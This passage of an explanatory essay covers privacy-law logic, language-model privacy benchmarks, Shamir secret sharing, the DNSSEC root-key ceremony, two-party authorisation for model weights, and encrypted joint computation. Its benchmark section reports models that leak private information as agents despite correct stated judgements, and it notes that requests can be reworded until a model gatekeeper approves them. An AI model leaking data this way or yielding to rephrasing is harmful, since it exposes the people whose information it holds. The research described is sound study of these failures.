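Because of such duties, Barth and his co-authors distinguished two meanings of compliance. An action is *weakly compliant* if it meets all the requirements that apply now, given what has happened so far. It is *strongly compliant* if, in addition, the parties could later fulfil every duty it creates.

Suppose a hospital and a research group agree that anyone who receives patient data must report the findings to a patients' association within 30 days. Under another clause, nothing derived from the data may leave the hospital. Accepting the data breaks no rule at the time, so it is weakly compliant. But it isn't strongly compliant, because nothing the researcher does afterward can satisfy both clauses.

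The distinction affects who deserves the blame. *Formally Ensuring the Permissibility of Obligations in Security and Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, 2013) gives the case of Cignet, a health centre in Maryland that had to pay $1.3 million for 41 violations of patients' right under HIPAA to see their own records. The penalty is fair only if the rest of HIPAA allowed Cignet to hand the records over.

A program can check weak compliance in practice. For the simpler logic of 2006, standard procedures could also answer questions about future requirements. But a realistic translation of HIPAA needs a richer logic that can express statements about all messages and all patients. Chowdhury proved that strong compliance is *undecidable* in that richer logic, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

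Chowdhury's workaround is to check once, in advance, whether the policy guarantees that every weakly compliant action is also strongly compliant. That question is also undecidable in general, but a partly automated method succeeded for Chowdhury's own reading of HIPAA. Parties who plan to share control over data or a model could run a similar check before they sign, while contradictory clauses are still easy to fix. The check would show only that everyone can keep their promises. Software can detect that a party has missed a deadline, but it usually can't make anyone act.

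### Two whole laws in logic

The 2006 paper translated only five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA, as a demonstration. DeYoung and his co-authors later translated all the parts of both laws that regulate particular transmissions, which took about 120 pages including the legal text and explanations. They also estimated how much human effort a hospital or bank would need to check each clause for each disclosure.

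| | HIPAA | GLBA |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses translated | 84 | 15 |
| Positive norms | 58 | 0 |
| Negative norms | 7 | 5 |
| Exceptions | 19 | 10 |
| Clauses needing no human check per disclosure | 17 | 8 |
| Clauses needing a brief check by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| Clauses needing a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

HIPAA forbids any disclosure it doesn't list, so it consists mostly of permissions, while GLBA allows any disclosure it doesn't rule out and so has no explicit permissions. For an agreement over something as sensitive as model weights, the HIPAA pattern is safer because it forbids any case the drafters forgot.

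Some passages could not be translated into checkable rules at all. The companion report, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), gives the example of a section of GLBA that tells agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for keeping customer records secure. The section does not describe any particular transmission as lawful or unlawful, so a program cannot check transmissions against it.

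DeYoung and his co-authors also found a loophole in GLBA. A company that receives customer information from a bank may pass it on only to companies to which the bank could lawfully have sent it directly. But this restriction covers only companies that received the information from a financial institution. If a bank sends a file to company A, and A lawfully sends it to company B, the restriction doesn't cover B, which may send the file to anyone. DeYoung and his co-authors propose basing the rule on where the information originated, so that it would bind every later holder. The loophole is a legal version of the copy problem, because a rule tied to one transfer doesn't bind those who later receive a copy.

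Purposes have a similar weakness. HIPAA lets a hospital send records to a public health authority to control disease, but the researchers found nothing in it that settles whether the authority may later use them for something else. Applying the purpose to later use too protects patients better, but it could also hurt them. If a doctor sends a blood sample's details to a laboratory for analysis and forgets to list billing as a purpose, the laboratory can't charge for the test and might not run it. Parties to a new agreement can avoid the ambiguity by stating whether a purpose limits only the transfer or all later use as well.

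### What the program hands back to people

Almost every clause in both laws depends on what a message contains, and doctors write in free text, so somebody has to decide whether a letter that mentions "her usual tablets" discloses a diagnosis. Purpose is even harder to determine, because the same letter can serve treatment or marketing. Some clauses also depend on belief. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime. A program that left out this condition would let the hospital send the police the records of everyone who died there.

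Even clauses that don't require a person to check each disclosure rely on earlier human work. A bank's lawyers can approve one standard privacy notice, and a program then only has to confirm that each customer received it. A hospital can set up an information desk whose staff see only the patient directory and answer only directory enquiries. The desk's disclosures can then have only one purpose, so nobody has to check the purpose of each one.

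For everything else, *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, presents a program that marks each condition in a policy as true, false or unknown. A condition may be unknown because it is subjective, concerns the future or depends on an unavailable database. The program settles as much of the policy as it can and returns the rest. For the referral to the heart specialist, it might confirm the roles and the type of information and return only the question of whether the purpose was treatment. It can run again on what is left as more records arrive, and new information never overturns its earlier answers. In tests on simulated hospital logs, it handled the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule at a realistic scale.

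The program could run before a disclosure or after it. Datta and his co-authors designed it mainly for audits afterwards. DeYoung and his co-authors explain that a hospital doctor in an emergency can't wait for someone to confirm the purpose of opening a file, so the system should assume the purpose is legitimate and let auditors check later. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues note in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* that existing methods for checking rules while a system runs saved time and memory but could express fewer rules.

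Assuming that an unknown condition is met makes sense in a hospital, where delay can kill patients and the hospital can discipline its staff afterward. It makes much less sense for model weights or secret test questions, because an audit might reveal a leak only after a copy has left. For those, a request with an unknown condition should wait for a person to decide.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read free text and guess at purposes, two tasks that logic leaves to people. Researchers have therefore built many tests of whether models respect contextual integrity. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, ConfAIde. It gave models short descriptions of who collects what information and for what use, adapted from Martin and Nissenbaum's surveys of the public. It also tested how models handled information that people disclosed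 in conversation. The overview in *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a proposal for enforcing privacy rules when models search documents, reports that models often revealed information that the norms of the context forbade them to share.

PrivacyLens (Shao et al., 2024) tests behaviour as well as judgement. Its 493 scenarios are drawn from privacy laws, public opinion and research on privacy. Each starts as a *seed* that gives values for the theory's five parameters. PrivacyLens expands the seed into a short story, then into a record of the work of an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email). Researchers can then ask a model whether the flow would be acceptable, and separately observe what it does when it has to finish the agent's task.

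According to the summary of findings in *IDP-Bench* (2026), leading models of the time leaked private information in over 25% of interactions, and their behaviour as agents often did not match their answers to direct questions. For example, an assistant with access to the woman's calendar might say that her employer should not hear about her heart disease, but then mention her cardiologist appointment when asked to write to her employer requesting Tuesday morning off. A good score on questions about norms is therefore weak evidence that a model will protect private information.

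Newer tests also cover memory, since many assistants now keep facts about a user from one conversation to the next. CIMemories, a 2025 test by Mireshghallah and other researchers, measures how models handle these facts as they accumulate. A fact that is appropriate to share for one task may be inappropriate for the next, so a model can't pass by withholding everything sensitive.

*It Takes Two* (2026) used CIMemories to compare training methods on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Without special training, the model leaked about 26% of attributes at least once over 48 tasks. CI-RL, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason about contextual integrity, reduced this share only to about 21%. The paper's own method, SelfCI, trains the model on its own outputs and kept the share below 5%.

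That is a large improvement, though the test has flaws. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use CIMemories for its main experiments because many of the memories make no sense on their own and much of the released dataset lacks labels showing which disclosures are appropriate.

Instructions alone can also reduce leaks. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoned explicitly about contextual integrity before acting. The models leaked less on PrivacyLens but were also less helpful because they held back more. Leakage still fell after the researchers adjusted for the loss of helpfulness.

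Such gains may not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, can make a model stop following context-dependent privacy norms even when the examples are harmless. This happened both when the model used tools and when it drew on memory. Anyone who relies on a model as a gatekeeper would have to test it again after each update, and the other parties would need a say over who may update it.

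*Privacy Conductor* (October 2026) cites a test of agents that work with company documents, in which larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Other recent tests examine harder kinds of flow. *IDP-Bench* covers information that concerns several people at once. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for risks that build up across an agent's separate sessions, similar to the case of the insurer who works out a diagnosis from a fitness tracker.

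### Do the tests measure privacy?

In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that most of this research borrows the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They judged nine works, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, against four of the theory's basic claims. Seven of the nine described flows with all five parameters. Only CI-Bench treated privacy as appropriate flow; the others measured things such as leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of regulations. None used genuine social norms as its standard, and none examined whether the norms were legitimate, as Nissenbaum's weighing of interests, values and purposes requires.

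The most important complaint is the one about norms. Some of the tests took their right answers from law, but photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Others relied on surveys or small groups of annotators, eight people in one case. The theory can support reporting infections to health officials, but if patients in a survey opposed it, a model that agreed with them would score well even though it got the norm wrong.

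*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its flows from real court decisions and uses the rulings as the right answers. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's objection applies to this test too, because a ruling is still law, even though it looks more authoritative.

The tests can reasonably be defended. Three of the nine works deliberately left the legitimacy of norms out of scope, and knowing whether a model follows a rule is useful even if someone else has to decide whether the rule is good. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept much of this. They don't consider the existing work obsolete, and they would let researchers use parts of the framework to check legal compliance or gauge preferences, as long as the researchers don't claim to be measuring privacy as the theory defines it. DeYoung and his co-authors took this kind of care in 2010, when they warned that their "norms" were clauses turned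 into formulas, which might not match any appropriate social norm.

For flow governance, the narrower claim is often enough because the parties have already agreed on the rule. The tests can't show that the right parties took part in that agreement.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's other criticism is more damaging to the idea of a model as gatekeeper. None of the works they reviewed accounted for the fact that language models can change their answer when someone rewords a question or reorders the options. Someone who wants access could keep rephrasing a request until the model approves it. They suggest asking each question in several wordings and following the answer given by a majority, or a larger share, of the responses. This resembles a k-of-n threshold but gives less protection, because all the votes come from the same model and may share the same mistake.

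### Dividing approval between people and machines

A program can check a condition most reliably when it refers to an event in a trustworthy record. It can confirm that a deadline hasn't passed, that a doctor held a certain role on a certain day, or that two of three named organisations have signed a request. For purposes and beliefs, which no record contains, an agreement can require a signed statement, such as a named doctor's statement that a disclosure is for treatment. The program then checks the signature, and the doctor is responsible for the statement being true. Systems of shared control also rely on this division of labour, with the program counting approvals after people have judged whether to give them.

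When nobody has time to sign, the parties can limit what a system can see, as with the hospital's information desk. *Privacy Conductor* applies this approach to language models, enforcing the rules through the system's design instead of leaving the decision to the model. In 2024, Bagdasaryan and colleagues took a related approach, giving an agent access only to information relevant to its task. An assistant that never sees the woman's diagnosis can't mention it to her employer. Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and if another language model decides, the same doubts apply to it.

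A language model could still help by reading long requests and flagging for a person any whose output might reveal something nobody had agreed to. A mistake in that role loses the parties some time, but if the model can approve requests alone, a mistake can release a copy that nobody can recall, and even a failure rate below 5% is too high.

People also need to settle what happens when the program and the agreement seem to conflict. Chowdhury points out that American judges have the final word on whether someone has complied with a privacy law, and no translation of the law into logic binds them. A private agreement also needs a person or body with authority to decide that the formula is wrong.

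## Splitting a key among several holders

If a program counts the approvals, its administrator can change the program and remove the parties' protection. Splitting an encryption key among the approvers fixes that weakness. Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key.

### From padlocks to a line on a graph

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. Two different groups cannot share a lock, because together they contain at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

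Shamir used arithmetic instead of locks. Two points on a graph determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A secret number can therefore be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder can receive one point on that line.

To split the secret 5 under a 2-of-3 rule, the dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The three holders receive the *shares* f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. All the arithmetic is modulo 31, so the numbers run from 0 to 30 and then start again, and 33 counts as 2.

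The first two holders can recover the secret by stepping back along the line. It rises by f(2) − f(1) with each step, so its height at zero is

f(0) = f(1) − (f(2) − f(1)) = 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

The second and third holders can do it too, since 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5, and so can the first and third, since (3 × 8 − 14) ÷ 2 = 5.

Acting alone, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8. If the secret is 5, the slope is 3. If the secret is 20, the slope is 19, because 20 + 19 = 39, which counts as 8. Each of the 31 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random from all 31, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. Without the clock arithmetic, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could have ruled out every secret above 8. The modulus is a prime number so that the same argument works for every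 share. No amount of computing power helps a lone holder, because the share doesn't contain the missing information.

For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve with more bends. A k-of-n scheme takes a polynomial

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Holder number i receives q(i). Any k points fix the polynomial, while k − 1 points leave every secret equally possible. Under this scheme the eleven scientists need one number each. A real key is far larger than 5, so the dealer picks a larger prime or cuts the key into blocks and shares each block separately.

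The dealer can add a holder by calculating another point, without changing the existing shares. The dealer can also replace all the shares and keep the same secret, by drawing a new line through the same starting height. With a slope of 10, the shares become 15, 25 and 4. A thief who stole the first holder's 8 last year and the second holder's 25 this year would calculate 2 × 8 − 25 = −9, which counts as 22, instead of the secret, 5. The holders have to destroy their old shares, because any two of those still give the secret.

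Some holders can also have more shares than others. In Shamir's example, signing a company's cheques requires three shares. The president has three, each vice-president has two, and every other executive has one, so the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs one colleague.

### What a threshold costs

When a key is split among n holders and any k of them can use it, at least k holders must conspire to misuse it. If at least n − k + 1 holders are absent or refuse, the key can't be used, because at most k − 1 remain.

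| Rule | Colluding holders who can misuse the key | Absent or unwilling holders who can block it | Shares the group can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle columns always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of holders, making misuse harder makes obstruction easier by the same amount. Under the 5-of-5 rule, a fire in one holder's house could permanently destroy the key and leave anything that only this key could decrypt unreadable. Shamir recommended choosing n = 2k − 1, as in the first two rows, so that the key survives the loss of k − 1 shares and stays secret even if k − 1 others are stolen.

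Adding holders improves both figures only if the holders are independent of one another. Five directors who report to the same chief executive may vote as one, and five holders who must all fly to the same building can all miss the same meeting. Both problems have occurred in the best-documented case of a split key.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system is the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that software can detect a forged entry. Signatures at each level of the directory confirm the keys of the level below, and the chain starts with a single *root key signing key*. Anyone who controlled that key could sign false keys, and software worldwide that checks the signatures would accept them.

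Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the root key. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, and publishes its procedures under the name of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The root key signs only other keys. The company Verisign holds the key that signs the directory's top-level entries from day to day, and nobody may take part in controlling both keys.

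ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four different roles to access and use the root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires nine for a signing ceremony, adding a second witness and a technician.

| Role | Number of people | What they hold | Needed for signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | At least 2 per site | The guard key to the deposit boxes | 1 |
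| Internal Witness | At least 2 per site | No key, but the administrator can't enter the safe room without one | 2 |
| Safe Security Controller | 4 per site | The combination to one of two safes | 1 for each safe |
| System Administrator | At least 2 per site | Codes for the door and alarm systems | 1 |
| Crypto Officer | 7 per site | A key to a deposit box containing a smartcard | 3 |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | 7 in total | A share of the key that decrypts the backups | 0 |

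The Crypto Officers and Recovery Key Share Holders must not be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current fourteen Crypto Officers under thirteen countries. Both groups are supposed to serve limited terms, but one Crypto Officer and three of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders have served since 2010.

The ceremonies take place about every three months, at either a site in Virginia or one in California. The root key is kept in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that does the signing internally and exports the key only in encrypted form. The Safe Security Controllers open one safe containing the device and another containing the deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, the Crypto Officer's and the administrator's. Three Crypto Officers take out their smartcards and insert them one at a time. They also enter a PIN,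 but it adds no secrecy because IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card.

The staff then load Verisign's new keys and check that nobody has altered the file in transit. For example, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read out the file's digital fingerprint, in person or by telephone. The device signs the keys for the next quarter, in nine overlapping periods, and everything goes back into the safes in sealed bags. A typical ceremony takes three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, and the operator invites more than three Crypto Officers each time in case someone's flight is late.

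Anyone can check most of this afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the signing computer's operating system and the logs of each signing. The operator keeps its audit records for at least ten years. This partly addresses the problem of who oversees the overseer, because a signature that the participants hadn't planned would be hard to hide from viewers, although viewers can't approve or block one.

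### How likely is collusion?

The practice statement puts the chance of a colluding group among the trusted people at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of them are dishonest. The arithmetic supports this. The chance that at least three of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. A thief would also need an administrator, a witness and a controller for each of the two safes. If two people can fill each of these four positions, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, per position. The combined chance is 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴, or about one in three million.

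The multiplication assumes that people become dishonest independently. But administrators and witnesses work for the same organisation, and its management, or a government with power over it, could instruct them all at once. If everyone on the operator's side cooperated, only the Crypto Officers, who are outsiders, would stand in the way, and the chance would be 0.38%, or roughly one in 270.

### When the holders can't come

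Under a 3-of-7 rule, the key can't be used if five holders are absent. In early 2020 the pandemic threatened to keep all the Crypto Officers at home. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the operator had chosen people from around the world to reduce risk. Living far apart makes it harder for them to conspire, but it also meant that closed borders could keep nearly all of them from attending.

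The ceremony went ahead in California on 23 April 2020. According to Kühne's account on RIPE Labs, a website for network engineers, four of the outside holders handed their credentials to the operator's staff, who acted for them while they took part remotely. The participants also signed nine months of keys instead of three so they wouldn't have to meet again soon. The outside holders had consented, but the operator's employees held enough cards during that ceremony to meet the threshold.

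The operator can also act without the Crypto Officers' consent. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the Crypto Officers can't attend and the current signatures are about to expire, staff drill open the deposit boxes on film. ICANN (2020) told a workshop during the pandemic that staff had already drilled two boxes, both belonging to holders who were resigning. The practice statement lets the operator's own management decide whether to depart from normal procedure in a disaster, but management must document the decision and make it known. The Crypto Officers can therefore make misuse conspicuous but can't prevent it, since the boxes, the safes and the signing device are all in the operator's buildings.

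The backups have stronger protection. The operator stores encrypted copies of the root key, and has split the key that decrypts them among seven Recovery Key Share Holders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. They keep their shares in their own bank deposit boxes or similar places, and must prove once a year that they still have them. The operator can't drill into those boxes, and four shares would reveal nothing about the decryption key. But a dishonest operator wouldn't need the backups as long as it had a working device and could drill into the other boxes.

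If three or more recovery holders were unavailable after every device had failed, nobody could restore the root key. Verisign would have at least 33 days of signatures left. The operator would create a new key and publish it within 48 hours, and the many organisations that run checking software would get at least 30 days to install it, which leaves about a day to spare. The recovery holders can withhold the old key, but they can't stop the operator from replacing it. Only the organisations that run the checking software could refuse the replacement, and their own systems would stop working if they did.

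### Replacing the root key

The operator replaced the key this autumn with one called KSK-2024, years later than planned. According to a timeline presented in June 2026 at NOG.fi, a meeting of network operators, the operator had intended to change the key in 2021, but the outside holders couldn't travel in 2020 or 2021. It generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the model of signing device was being retired.

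Software around the world had to accept the new key, KSK-2024, before the old one stopped signing. The operator published it in January 2025, and by July 2026 ICANN had reported that more than 95% of the systems that send back data had adopted it. KSK-2024 took over signing on 11 October 2026. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, software still accepts the old key, which the operator plans to revoke on 11 January 2027 and remove on 22 March.

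Until the revocation, the operator can still reverse the change. At the November ceremony the participants signed four alternative sets of keys, one to carry the change forward, one to extend the current phase and two to back out. This lets a group that is hard to assemble approve several contingencies at one meeting. But the operator leaves with approvals it may never need, and the holders have to trust it to choose among them properly.

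### Two approvals for model weights

AI companies face a version of the same problem, because a single employee with access to a model's weights could copy them. Under *two-party authorisation*, an employee who requests access needs a second authorised person to approve the request.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed itself to two-party authorisation for access to model weights in May 2025, when it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including this one, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Some of the other controls support two-party authorisation. Limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic lists in its report on the safeguards, make it slow to remove files as large as a model's weights. Rules on changing the company's systems also matter, because an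 attacker who can rewrite the approval software can bypass the approval requirement.

In the terms of the table above, two-party authorisation is a 2-of-n rule, where n is everyone who has the power to approve. This is convenient because work can continue as long as any two of them are available, but any two can also misuse the weights. With 20 authorised employees, there are 190 possible pairs. If 5% of people are dishonest, as the root key operator assumes, the chance that at least two of the 20 are dishonest is about 26%, compared with 0.7% for a group of three. The 5% may be far too high for a company's most trusted engineers, but the length of the list still matters as much as the number of signatures.

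Two-party authorisation can also be just a setting in the access software. The company's systems then hold the complete weights, or the complete key to them, and the software releases them after two approvals. An administrator who can edit the approval count or add a false approver can bypass this check. With Shamir's scheme, an administrator with one share can't turn a 2-of-3 rule into a 1-of-3 rule, because the other share needed to rebuild the key isn't on any system the administrator controls. A company can make the setting harder to bypass by requiring several people to approve any change to the access software, but the protection still depends on the software that enforces that requirement.

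A company could encrypt its stored weights and split the key among several people. This would suit backups and models the company no longer offers. It would help much less with a model in daily use, because the weights have to be readable on many machines at all hours and the company could not gather the key holders each time one of those machines restarted.

The protection a split key gives depends on who holds the shares as well as on how securely the key is split. Two employees of the same company can stop a lone thief, a bribed engineer or an intruder with one stolen password. They are unlikely to stop the company, since the same manager may be able to instruct or replace them both. Even a mathematically perfect split between them therefore gives an evaluator, a government or the public no guarantee about what the company will do with its model. Such a guarantee requires at least one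 necessary share to be held by someone the company can't instruct.

The root key's outside holders have no contract that obliges them to turn up, and an AI company would hesitate to let its business depend on holders without one. It would probably also want to choose the outsiders and hold a drill. Outsiders have taken part reliably in managing the root key for sixteen years, but they meet a few times a year to approve a short, predictable task. Requests to use model weights are more frequent and harder to judge.

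### One machine with the whole key

Shamir's cheque-signing company also illustrates a weakness in splitting a key. Three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir points out that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret, but this is true only while it is idle. During signing it holds the entire key, and a machine that has been tampered with could keep a copy and sign later cheques without the executives' cards.

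The root key's operator limits this danger by using a tamper-resistant device, testing it before use and filming what people do with it. This works well for signatures because only the signature needs to leave the device, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from it.

Model weights and medical records are harder to protect this way, because the key only unlocks a much larger file. Some machine has to decrypt that file, and whoever controls the machine can then copy the decrypted version. To keep a veto over the next use, the holders would have to compute on their shares without combining them.

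## Computing on data that no single party can decrypt

Several people can add and multiply secret numbers without any of them learning what the numbers are. The simplest method, *additive sharing*, splits each secret into random pieces that add up to it. Suppose Ana and Ben share the number 7, using the same arithmetic modulo 31 as before. A dealer picks a random number from 0 to 30 for Ana, say 20, and gives Ben 18, because 20 + 18 = 38, which equals 7 modulo 31. Ana learns nothing about the secret from her 20, because each possible secret matches exactly one number that Ben might hold. Recovering the secret requires both pieces, whereas Shamir's k-of-n scheme can work with some pieces missing.

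### Arithmetic on shares

The dealer also splits the number 4, giving 25 to Ana and 10 to Ben. To add the two secrets, Ana adds her pieces and gets 45, which counts as 14. Ben adds his and gets 28. If they decide to reveal the result, they add 14 and 28 and get 42, which counts as 11. They exchange no messages until then, and they never rebuild the 7 or the 4.

Multiplication is harder. The product is (20 + 18) × (25 + 10), which multiplies out into four parts. Ana can work out 20 × 25 alone, and Ben can work out 18 × 10. But 20 × 10 and 18 × 25 each combine one of Ana's numbers with one of Ben's, so they have to communicate without showing each other their numbers.

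The usual solution is a *multiplication triple*, or Beaver triple. It consists of two random numbers and their product, here a = 3, b = 5 and c = 15, which someone prepares and splits in advance. Ana and Ben each hold a piece of all three numbers, but neither knows the numbers themselves. They subtract a from the 7 and b from the 4, piece by piece, and publish the two differences.

| Number | Ana's piece | Ben's piece | Total modulo 31 | Public? |
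|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 22 | 3 | No |
| b | 9 | 27 | 5 | No |
| c = a × b | 21 | 25 | 15 | No |
| d = 7 − a | 20 − 12 = 8 | 18 − 22 = 27 | 4 | Yes |
| e = 4 − b | 25 − 9 = 16 | 10 − 27 = 14 | 30, the same as −1 | Yes |
| 7 × 4 | 10 | 18 | 28 | Only if they agree |

The last row follows from writing the secrets as d + a and e + b:

7 × 4 = (d + a) × (e + b) = c + d × b + e × a + d × e = 15 + 20 − 3 − 4 = 28

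Ana and Ben know d and e, so they can each apply this formula to their own pieces. Ana gets 21 + 4 × 9 − 12 − 4 = 41, which counts as 10. Only she includes the final term, d × e, so that it is added once. Ben gets 25 + 4 × 27 − 22 = 111, which counts as 18.

The published 4 doesn't reveal the 7, because a could have been any number from 0 to 30, and each possible secret fits exactly one value of a. Each triple is safe to use only once. If Ana and Ben used the same triple to multiply a secret 12, they would publish 12 − 3 = 9, and anyone could subtract the earlier 4 to learn that the two secrets differ by 5. A long computation therefore needs many triples.

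The dealer who prepares the triples could also learn the private inputs. A dealer who knows that a is 3 and sees the published 4 can add them to get the 7. Ana and Ben must either trust the dealer not to read their messages or generate the triples together, which takes more work.

Multiplications take time as well as messages, because when one depends on the result of another, Ana and Ben have to wait for each other's message before they can continue. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that run language models on hidden data. They explain that prepared triples let the parties do a whole matrix multiplication in a single exchange of messages. Matrix multiplications are the bulk of an ordinary language model's work, but the steps between them take many exchanges. One such step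 is softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn a model's internal scores into proportions that add up to one. These steps take up most of the running time, especially when the parties are far apart.

All this communication has one advantage for flow governance. Ben has to take part in every multiplication, so he knows which program he is helping to run and can stop at any point.

### A joint key that nobody assembles

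Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant messages because one computer can run the whole computation on encrypted data. But normally one person holds the key that decrypts the results. *Threshold homomorphic encryption* gives each party a share of the secret key, and the parties decrypt together without putting the shares in one place.

Aloufi and Hu (2019), in *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys*, describe a scheme of this kind. Small numbers modulo 31 show the main idea:

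1. Three sites choose the secrets 2, 4 and 5. Each multiplies its secret by a public number, 6, and publishes the answer: 12, 24 and 30.
2. Anyone can add these up. The total is 66, which counts as 4, and this is the *joint public key*.
3. To encrypt the number 9, someone picks a random number, say 3, and sends the pair 3 × 6 = 18 and 3 × 4 + 9 = 21.
4. To decrypt it, each site multiplies the 18 by its own secret. The answers, 5, 10 and 28, are the *partial decryptions*. They add up to 43, which counts as 12.
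5. Subtracting gives 21 − 12 = 9.

The full secret key is 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, but nobody ever calculates it. If one site withholds its partial decryption, the others can't find the 12 they need to subtract.

With numbers this small, anyone could divide the published 12 by 6 and find the first site's secret. Real schemes use long polynomials instead of single numbers and add a little random noise to everything the sites publish, which makes the division infeasible. Decryption removes the noise.

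Adding two encrypted pairs, part by part, gives an encryption of the sum. Multiplying encrypted values also requires *evaluation keys*, which the sites create together during setup. A computer with those keys can run any computation they support without further approval. The sites' approval is needed again only to read the result, so they can't veto each step of the computation, which Ben could do.

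Changing which parties must help to decrypt a result can require encrypting the same model again. Aloufi and Hu consider several companies that each own a model and serve many clients. If every client must help to decrypt its own results, the companies need a separate joint key for each client, and each company must upload a separate encrypted copy of its model for each client. Aloufi and Hu propose that the companies keep one joint key among themselves and combine it with a client's key when a request arrives, so that each company uploads only one copy.

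### A survival model across three sites

Hospitals often want to fit a statistical model to all their patients without pooling the records. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, October 2026) demonstrates how they could do this with a joint key. Narasimhan, a statistician at Stanford, used *Cox regression*, a standard method in medical statistics, to estimate how five measures of gene activity in a tumour relate to the risk of death. The data covered 235 people with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, of whom 133 had died. The median follow-up was 2.8 years.

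Fitting the model means trying one set of five coefficients after another and scoring how well each set explains who died and when. Cox regression suits encryption because, if the analyst lets each site have its own underlying death rate, the overall score is simply the sum of the sites' scores. Each trial is one round:

1. An aggregator sends all three sites the coefficients to try.
2. Each site calculates its score from its own unencrypted records, encrypts that single number and sends it back.
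3. The aggregator adds the three encrypted numbers.
4. The aggregator obtains the decrypted total, and ordinary statistical software uses it to choose the next coefficients.

In a simpler version, the aggregator holds the only secret key. Every coefficient matched the same fit without encryption to within 4.76 × 10⁻¹⁰. The aggregator's software decrypts only the total of the sites' scores, but the aggregator could use its key to decrypt each score separately. The sites therefore have to trust it much as they would if they had sent their scores unencrypted.

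The threshold version removes the need for that trust by creating the key in a chain. Site 1 generates a secret share and a public key. Site 2 updates the public key with its own secret share and passes it on. Site 3 does the same, and the sites then encrypt everything with the final public key. Only public keys move along the chain. To read a total, the aggregator sends the encrypted sum to all three sites and combines the partial decryptions they return.

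This version matched the unencrypted fit to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹², a difference far too small to matter medically. In both fits, for example, a one-unit increase in a measure of how fast the tumour cells multiply was associated with a death rate about 35% higher.

Narasimhan simulated all the sites in one session of the statistical software R, where code acting for one site could have accessed another site's secret share. The patients came from a published dataset, which Narasimhan divided by tumour subtype into "sites" of 115, 71 and 49 people. The software package includes no way to send messages between real hospitals. Narasimhan reports no running time and makes no claims about performance. The demonstration is good evidence that encryption leaves the statistics intact, but it can't show how well three hospitals would run such a system with slow connections, absent staff and keys to look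 after.

A larger example used the same cohort and the same kind of joint key. It screened 6,416 measurements of gene activity, kept the 100 most closely associated with survival, and fitted a model that sets the coefficients of unhelpful measurements to zero. The encrypted procedure selected the same 39 measurements as an ordinary fit on the pooled data. It took 112 rounds, each ending with a joint decryption.

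### What the joint key governs

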